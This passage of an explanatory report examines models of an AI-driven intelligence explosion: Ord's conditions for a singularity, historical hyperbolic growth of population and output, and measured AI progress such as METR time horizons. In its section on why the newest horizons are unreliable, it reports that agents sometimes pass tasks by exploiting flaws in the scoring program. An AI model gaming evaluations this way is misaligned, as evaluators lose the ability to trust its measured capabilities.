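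The effect would be smaller if clever researchers could get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two at leading AI companies. In their baseline model, companies can replace compute easily, which allows an explosion driven by software alone. In a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, companies can hardly replace compute at all, which makes such an explosion very hard. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies run an experiment in which teams receive random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff,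 with twice the compute, or with both.

Compute can also limit how much a better algorithm helps. Some advances bring large gains only in very large training runs, which would explain why measured progress is faster at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where capability equals training compute T times the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to a million adds nothing without more compute. They add that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have found others that work well at the scale they had.

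Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of the process. Suppose two necessary stages each account for half the cost of training a system. If AI makes one stage a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call progress that stalls in this way a growth spurt. They also consider a loop that accelerates in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while the rest of the economy barely changes.

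Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This answers the concern about bottlenecks when people are the constraint, but less fully when the constraint is a factory, a power supply or an experiment with a fixed running time, because speeding those up may require physical investment as well as more intelligence.

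### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that a feedback loop would keep intelligence growing rapidly for long. His best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow component can slow down a whole system, that chips face physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

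The eighteen-fold fall is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, so that β is above zero, but it does not show that β is larger than λ. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of chip density, which puts r close to 5, far above the threshold of 1. If AI did the chip research, and denser chips let companies run proportionally more AI researchers, this loop would accelerate.

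That calculation overstates the strength of the feedback loop, because it credits researchers with all the progress and ignores the rising cost of chip factories. But it shows why the same history can support both sides. Thorstad is right that progress would slow with a fixed research staff, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that this holds in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Davidson and colleagues reply that with automation the staff is no longer fixed, because its size depends on the technology it improves.

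Thorstad's argument from linear gains is weaker than his points about bottlenecks and physical limits, because whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale, as the chess ratings showed. Bottlenecks and physical limits don't rule out ten doublings, which might be enough to transform society, but they make it unsafe to assume that a law fitted to the first few will hold for fifty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

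### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Under the power law dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power law, and that under other equations growth can be faster than exponential and still remain finite at every date.

Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate f(A)/A rises without limit as A rises. To find out whether there is a singularity, add up the time that A spends at each level. A small rise dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the climb from A₀ to infinity takes

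t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that date. Otherwise, it stays finite forever, however steep it gets.

For dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of dA/(A log A) is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Writing B = log A gives dB/dt = B, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential. The sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 from the previous section grows this way. If each step takes a century, the whole rise takes 300 years.

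Ord suggests how such a law could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and they learn from each other, so each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the same equation for the same reason. Ord admits that a little duplicated work or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas would change the result.

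Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that growth is hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a measure, A, that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, A rises about 310-fold in the first year but is finite at every date. In continuous form, the growth rate after t months is 0.1t, and A = e^(0.05t²). If each step took a century instead of a month, the first three steps would add 72% over 300 years.

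Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot settle whether a singularity lies ahead. The integral depends on f at every higher level of A, and slow growth at one level can be followed by faster growth at another. An exponent above 1 in this year's data is some evidence for a singularity, but only if there is also reason to expect the same law to continue.

### Generation time

A differential equation assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the next one. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

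If AI improves in discrete steps that each take the same time, there can be no singularity, no matter how much each system improves on the last. For example, if dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in cycles, the smooth curve reaches infinity after one cycle. In the stepwise version, each new system's level is the previous level plus its square, which gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, so after one cycle the level has only doubled. This growth is still super-exponential, but the level stays finite because any finite period contains a finite number of steps, each of which adds a finite amount.

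A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Ord's theorem states two conditions that are necessary and, taken together, sufficient:

- the generation times must have a finite sum
- the gains in A must add up to infinity

An infinite number of generations can fit into a finite time only if generation times approach zero quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If it takes 1/2^n years, the times are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they add up to one year.

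| Generation | Its length at 1/n years | Time elapsed | Its length at 1/2^n years | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10th | 37 days | 2.9 years | 8.6 hours | just under 1 year |
| 20th | 18 days | 3.6 years | 30 seconds | just under 1 year |
| 40th | 9 days | 4.3 years | 29 millionths of a second | just under 1 year |

The right-hand side of the table shows a singularity in which engineers, human or artificial, would have to design, build and test a new system in 30 seconds by the twentieth generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a smaller speed-up would be enough. The total time is finite if machines of the nth generation work n² times as fast as the first and generation times shrink accordingly, but infinite if they work only n times as fast.

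Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme processes, and working through them shows that a singularity has little to do with sudden change. In the first, generation times fall as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth cycle it has 620 digits. If the first cycle takes a year, these four cycles take just over two years, yet the process never has a singularity. In the second, generation times fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity about a hundred years after the start. But A is only about 70 after fifty years and about 226 after ninety, even though the cycles are extremely short by then.

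The doubling time cannot replace the generation time in this theorem. If each generation takes a year and multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Floors, ceilings and phases

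Generation times almost certainly have a lower limit. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades to develop, a better method for the main training run takes months, and a change to the software around an existing model can take seconds. The fastest improvements affect only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out unless the slower ones also advance. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening the time needed to train their successors, but did not suppose this could continue indefinitely.

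Once the generation time reaches its floor, the growth law depends on the gain per cycle. If each cycle adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, and its speed depends on the floor. With gains of 10% a cycle, the doubling time is about seven months if the floor is one month and about 36 years if the floor is five years.

Capability may also have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Progress could also stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Chan and colleagues name compute and data as the two limits that may slow software progress. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stall far below the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions of one often assume that it would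 reach them.

The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is still 99% of its original value. By the time A reaches half the ceiling, fewer than six doublings later, the relative growth rate has fallen to half its original value. Past data may therefore show hardly any sign of a nearby ceiling.

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence that he finds plausible:

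1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times shrink, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and A grows exponentially again at a much faster rate.
4. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each generation doubles A. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a floor, the generation times would add up to ten years, and there would be a singularity. With a floor of one month, generation times reach the floor after 24 generations and just over nine years, when A has risen about 17-million-fold. A then doubles every month. If the ceiling is 60 doublings above the starting level, A gets close to it about three years later, though growth slows near the end. If every generation took a hundred times as long, with a floor of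 about eight years, the same four phases would last roughly twelve centuries.

Progress could become dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord points out that AI might make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the human rate. A doubling time of one year would then fall to about five weeks, and a doubling time of a century would fall to ten years.

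## Checking the models against the long history of population and output

Christiano objected to Felten at Princeton CITP that super-exponential growth does happen, citing the long record of human population and output. He granted that world output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950 and that limits on resources and technology would eventually slow its growth. He saw the open question as whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year before then.

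Human history is the longest record of a feedback loop like the one in the previous section. More people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Researchers have fitted growth laws to this record since 1960, and their best-known forecast is for November 2026.

### A hyperbola for world population

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* that gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when world population would become infinite. They worked from 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

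Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains why von Foerster and his students let the population growth rate depend on the number of people, N. Under exponential growth, people need not affect one another. If two towns each grow by 1% a year, so does their combined population. But real people compete for land and copy each other's inventions. Von Foerster and his students therefore used the power law dN/dt = kN^p, and their data gave an exponent close to 2.

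When p = 2, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until the formula reaches infinity. The formula therefore gives 1.5% for 1960, 1.7% for 1968, 5% for late 2006 and 10% for late 2016. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and has since fallen by half. Even so, the formula's predictions were more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, as IBTimes UK notes. Population did not fall behind the curve until about 1993, 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

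If population had followed the curve after 1993, it would have doubled by 2010, again by 2018 and again by 2022. Instead it is about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) points out that the exact day was mostly a joke, but the curve is off by far more than a few days.

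The boom happened because medicine, sanitation and better food kept more children alive, not because parents had more of them. Origo explains that parents chose smaller families as fewer children died and as contraception and city life spread. Even if they hadn't, biology would have kept population from following the curve. If every couple raised eight children and a generation lasted 25 years, population would quadruple each generation, or grow about 5.5% a year. The formula's growth rate passed that in 2008. This limit is the human counterpart of the minimum generation time that Ord described for AI.

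### Why more people meant faster growth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason for the acceleration, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee. Suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea each year. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so technology improves at twice the rate. Suppose also that most people live near subsistence, so a technology that yields 1% more food soon raises the population by 1%. The growth rate of population then equals the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to population. This gives dN/dt = kN², the p = 2 hyperbola.

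Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years by measuring how the growth rate between successive dates depended on population at the start of each interval. Roodman reports Kremer's exponents as 2.03 and 2.22 in two versions of the test, close to what the simple theory predicts.

Lee's model has nearly the same mechanism as Kremer's but a different equation, whose solutions are double exponentials and never reach infinity. So even if Kremer was right that more people produce more ideas, population was not necessarily heading for a singularity.

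### A hyperbola for world output

World output may be a better guide than population to how much a society can invent. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to 36 estimates of it, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added random shocks to the power law, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes output and the change carries forward into later growth. Because of these shocks, the timing varies widely among twenty simulated histories that all start from the 10,000 BCE estimate. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one of them and still has not done so by 5000 CE in others.

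Roodman's preferred estimate of the exponent is p = 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. For population alone, the same method gives 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen so far.

When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047. The formula t = 1/((p − 1)g) from the previous section helps explain why. For output to reach infinity in 28 years with p = 1.55, it must already be growing at about 6.5% a year. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. At that rate, with the same exponent, output would reach infinity in the late 2060s.

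Roodman found the slowdown in his own tests. For each of several dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, then checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted. At every date tested since 1990, output was toward the low end of the simulated range.

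A reader of the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* made a more damaging comparison. World output grew by a little under 6% in 1955 and has doubled about four times since, yet the growth rate has fallen by almost half. The reader argued that at every earlier stage of history, four doublings had clearly raised the growth rate. With p = 1.55, four doublings would have raised it 4.6-fold, to more than 25% a year.

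Whether the slowdown will last depends on its cause. A later report for Open Philanthropy attributes it to falling birth rates. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output led to more workers, more capital and better technology, and growth in all three made output accelerate. From the late nineteenth century, higher output no longer led to more workers, and capital and technology alone were not enough to sustain the acceleration.

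Roodman considers steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. In standard economic models, growth settles at a constant rate only if the economist assumes that some input, such as technology or labour, grows at a constant rate by itself. Population could be that input, but population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7%. He therefore can't rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary pause in acceleration, or the start of a permanent slowdown.

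He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed to zero. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he named AI as the most plausible cause of another explosion, which "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

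### A chain of exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One version of his model adds several exponentials together. In the version he prefers, neighbouring modes can also support or displace each other.

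| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 to 230,000 years | about 2 million BCE | 420- to 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 to 909 years | between 4900 and 4700 BCE | 180- to 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 to 15 years | between 1903 and 2020 | still under way |

The ranges cover both versions. The simple sum also needs a fourth term, doubling every 58 years, to make the transition from farming to industry gradual enough. Hanson found no natural interpretation for this term.

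Both versions fit the data with an average error under 2%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so the closer fit is unsurprising.

A better test is to fit the models only to data up to 1900 and see how well they predict the twentieth century. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are less reliable about dates than about growth rates. But the growth rate is also in doubt, because output took 19 years to double after 2000, not the 6.3 years in his preferred version.

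Hanson then estimated how fast output would grow after another such step. In his preferred version, each mode doubles roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If a faster mode is possible and the next step is about as large, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a wider range of doubling times, from 18 days to four years. His possible starting dates for the new mode run from the 1960s, which passed without any such change, to 2162.

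The evidence for a step of that size is thin. It consists of three past steps, one of which leads from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output, two things Hanson says are not directly comparable. In the abstract of a later version, he claimed only that history "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days.

Roodman points out that an endless chain of such steps would also lead to a singularity. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and the next is 150 times as fast. If the first ten doublings take two weeks each, they take 20 weeks in total, the next ten take less than a day, and the ten after that take about nine minutes. So the two accounts differ more in how growth reaches a singularity than in whether it does.

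### Telling a hyperbola from a chain of exponentials

To compare the two accounts, one can plot the growth rate of output against the level of output on logarithmic axes. Hyperbolic growth gives a rising straight line with slope p − 1. A chain of exponentials gives a staircase, flat while a growth mode lasts and steep where one mode replaces another.

The long farming period is the best place to check the models. Output doubled about 7.6 times during Hanson's farming mode. Its growth rate would have risen about 18-fold over those doublings if output followed Roodman's hyperbola, but stayed constant if farming was a single exponential mode.

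An 18-fold difference ought to be easy to see, but the early figures are very rough. Kremer and Roodman both used population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman adopted margins of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

Suppose that output really doubled over a thousand years, a growth rate of 0.07% a year. If the estimate of starting output is half the true value, output appears to have quadrupled, and the growth rate comes out at 0.14%. If the estimate is 50% too high, it comes out at only 0.03%. Both errors are well within the margin for the year 1, but the higher rate is almost five times the lower, as large a change as four doublings of output would produce on Roodman's hyperbola.

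Different sets of estimates mostly agree to within 30%, partly because, as Roodman notes, scholars have copied and adjusted each other's figures. The output series is also not an independent check on the population series, since early output figures are mostly population multiplied by an income close to subsistence.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel therefore doubted that the data could support a continuous hyperbola. When he fitted a power law to population before 1700, the exponent fell between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. The evidence for acceleration thus depends heavily on the centuries after 1700. The date at which projected growth reaches infinity also depends on the period used. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extrapolating from growth between the years 0 and 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gives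 about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gives the late twentieth century.

Garfinkel also thought that the industrial revolution might have been a one-off change. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscles, taught few people to read and did almost no organised research. Modern societies differ in all these ways, which may have raised growth once even if no general law links growth to size. Chance events also affect the data. Maize and potatoes from the Americas probably fed much of the population growth in Europe, Asia and Africa after 1500, but a curve fitted to the data counts that growth as part of the long-term trend.

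Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against p = 2, although any p above 1 gives accelerating growth and a singularity. He added that claims about which curve fits better mean little without an explicit model of the random errors. But he was open to the view that growth speeds up in episodes, and his own results for the nineteenth century also suggest this.

Christiano compared growth over much longer periods, where errors matter less. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 0, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. This is a good argument against a single exponential, but a weaker one against a series of them. If the spread of farming sped up growth in one region after another, growth in the world total would also speed up. Christiano also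 conceded that the result depends on the early figures. If population only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives an earlier rise of about 100-fold, which is much more plausible.

They also disagreed about what a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies proves. Christiano argued that if growth has many separate causes, they should change at different times, making acceleration smoother. Garfinkel replied that historians see many of them change within the same few centuries, often because one change led to another. Neither thought the historical record was enough to resolve the disagreement, and Christiano's forecast from history alone was "maybe, maybe not".

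### How much warning each kind of growth gives

If output returned to a hyperbola with p = 1.55, starting from growth of 3.7% a year, anyone who followed the statistics could see growth accelerate for about three decades before it reached 10%. Output would first double in about 16 years, bringing growth to about 5% a year. The second doubling would take about 11 years and bring growth to about 8%, and the third would take about 7 years and bring it to about 12%.

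When an economy shifts to a faster growth mode, its growth rate barely changes until the new mode is already large. Hanson considered a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and begins to show in 2041. It raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, for example from 4% a year to 4.24%. Few economists would notice either change. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040. In *Testing My Growth Model*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that such a change might take five years.

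That example assumes that the old and new parts of the economy depend on each other, which slows the change. If the new part grew independently of the old, it could start at a millionth of the economy and catch up after 20 doublings, or 46 weeks. Catching up takes longer when the doubling time is longer, so a farming economy that started from the same share and doubled every 900 years would have needed about 18,000 years to overtake hunting.

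Watching the right part of the economy could give more warning than watching world totals. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled every 15 years or so since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. In hindsight the journals look like an early sign of industrial growth, but they would have been hard to pick out at the time, because many activities grow much faster than the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down as they run into its limits.

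### From people to machines

The historical record supports the first half of the argument about AI, that growth can accelerate for thousands of years when more minds produce more ideas and better ideas lead to more minds. It also shows that this loop can break while ideas are still improving, as it did in the demographic transition, when richer people stopped having larger families. If AI systems could do the work of people, the loop could resume because higher output could again buy more workers. The number of AI workers would then depend on chips, electricity and how much companies and governments were willing to pay for them.

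The historical exponents do not apply to machines. Roodman's exponent of 1.55 describes an economy in which a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and ideas spread from person to person. A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power to run another one. The population record also counts people without measuring how capable each one is, so it provides little evidence about what happens when minds improve.

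Even if p were 1.55 for AI, the formula would reach infinity in a little over three years if the first doubling took one year, but in about 2,800 years if that doubling took as long as a doubling of the farming economy.

Hanson's account suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows as fast as a possible new mode would. He pointed to computer hardware, whose performance had by then doubled every one to two years for decades, while world output was doubling about every 15 years.

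## Checking the models against measured AI progress

Hanson used computer hardware as his example of a small part of the economy that already grew fast. Researchers now measure AI systems directly, in data series that start in 2019 or later. The doubling times in these series could be constant, as in exponential growth, or keep shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth. They could also have shrunk once, when something in the industry changed, and stayed constant since.

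### METR's time horizons

The best-known series is METR's record of time horizons, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the 50% horizon. The professionals know less about each task than an employee would, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could finish in two hours.

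The table gives six of the values. METR (2026) published the first five in January, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives the last in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| AI system | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
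| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its November 2026 update, which is close to the 131 days METR gave in January for the period since 2023.

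The falling doubling times in the January figures could reflect a single change of pace in 2024 rather than a doubling time that keeps shrinking, because the three periods overlap and all end on the same date. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. If horizons had grown at exactly those two rates from 2019 to the end of 2025, the average doubling time would be 5.8 months since 2019, 4.4 months since 2023 and 3.6 months since 2024.

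Estimates for separate years are more informative. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures suggest that the doubling time was still shrinking, but the last two each cover a year or less and depend on a handful of systems.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older suite of 170 tasks gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The January suite of 228 tasks gave doubling times about a fifth shorter, although many of the tasks were the same.

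METR assumes that every doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon doubled about four times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), and three of those doublings were in the 2-to-30-minute range. Some of the speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from measuring difficulty in human working time rather than from faster progress.

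### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable on this suite.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that the estimate reveals little about the pace of progress. Anthropic released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was 5.3 hours. The low end of the interval implies no growth over that period, while the high end implies more than twelvefold growth, or a doubling about every three weeks.

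Results also depend on how METR scores cheating. An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR's reviewers look for such runs and re-score them. With so few long tasks, a few rulings can change the result. If a system passes 17 of the 31 long tasks and the reviewers disqualify three passes, its success rate on them drops from 55% to 45%, crossing the 50% line.

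Errors in the human times affect the level of the curve more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for people who failed a task. A plausible systematic error could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis did not test.

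In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

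METR has also compared growth curves directly and found that an exponential fitted data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is evidence against hyperbolic growth in those years, but the data leave out all systems since o3.

### Capability indices and pretraining

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen roughly in a straight line that became steeper in 2024. The technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

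Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. At 16.4 points a year, it would double every 3.7 months, which is a little faster. Neither result is independent confirmation, because the rule comes from systems that METR had already measured.

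OpenAI has published a third kind of series, which measures how well its systems predict text they have not seen. Systems gain this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by learning from a huge body of text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little text to test on.

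If the series is right, it bends much later than METR's does. Time horizons grew from minutes to hours while pretraining barely improved, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. AI progress may come from several sources that speed up and slow down at different times.

### A single change of slope

If a doubling time falls from seven months to four and stays there, growth is exponential both before and after the change, and every ten doublings after it take 40 months. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls by the same proportion with each doubling. A single drop in the doubling time is therefore weak evidence for hyperbolic growth unless it is followed by more drops or a steady decline.

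*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Companies spent little on it at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold, and then nearly tenfold again, without buying more chips. After that, its use of reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as its total computing power. The commentary therefore forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's November update, but the forecast period has another year to run.

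A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts' growth rates do. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising, which can make the combined growth look super-exponential.

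Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with the other 10% and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. It can never grow more than tenfold in a year, so there is no finite-time singularity. Hanson's sum of exponentials, which he fitted to world output, speeds up in the same way.

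### How much AI speeds up AI research

A stronger reason to expect further acceleration would be direct evidence that AI already helps to produce better AI. AI companies hold most of that evidence. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the software that runs finished models.

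Using agents more does not speed up research by the same factor. iXBT reports that the daily work done by agents rose elevenfold, from half a working day per researcher to 5.7 working days, but staff said the key ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came mostly from people. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa noted that faster coding helps only up to a limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck.

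OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. With the duplication exponent of λ = 0.6 from the earlier examples, a team with 60% of its staff works at about 74% of its former pace, so the agents would have to speed it up by about 36% to make up the loss. This rough estimate is based on staff opinion, but it is far below an elevenfold gain.

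Anthropic's evidence suggests a larger effect. The company had defined a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff.

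Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the finding that progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

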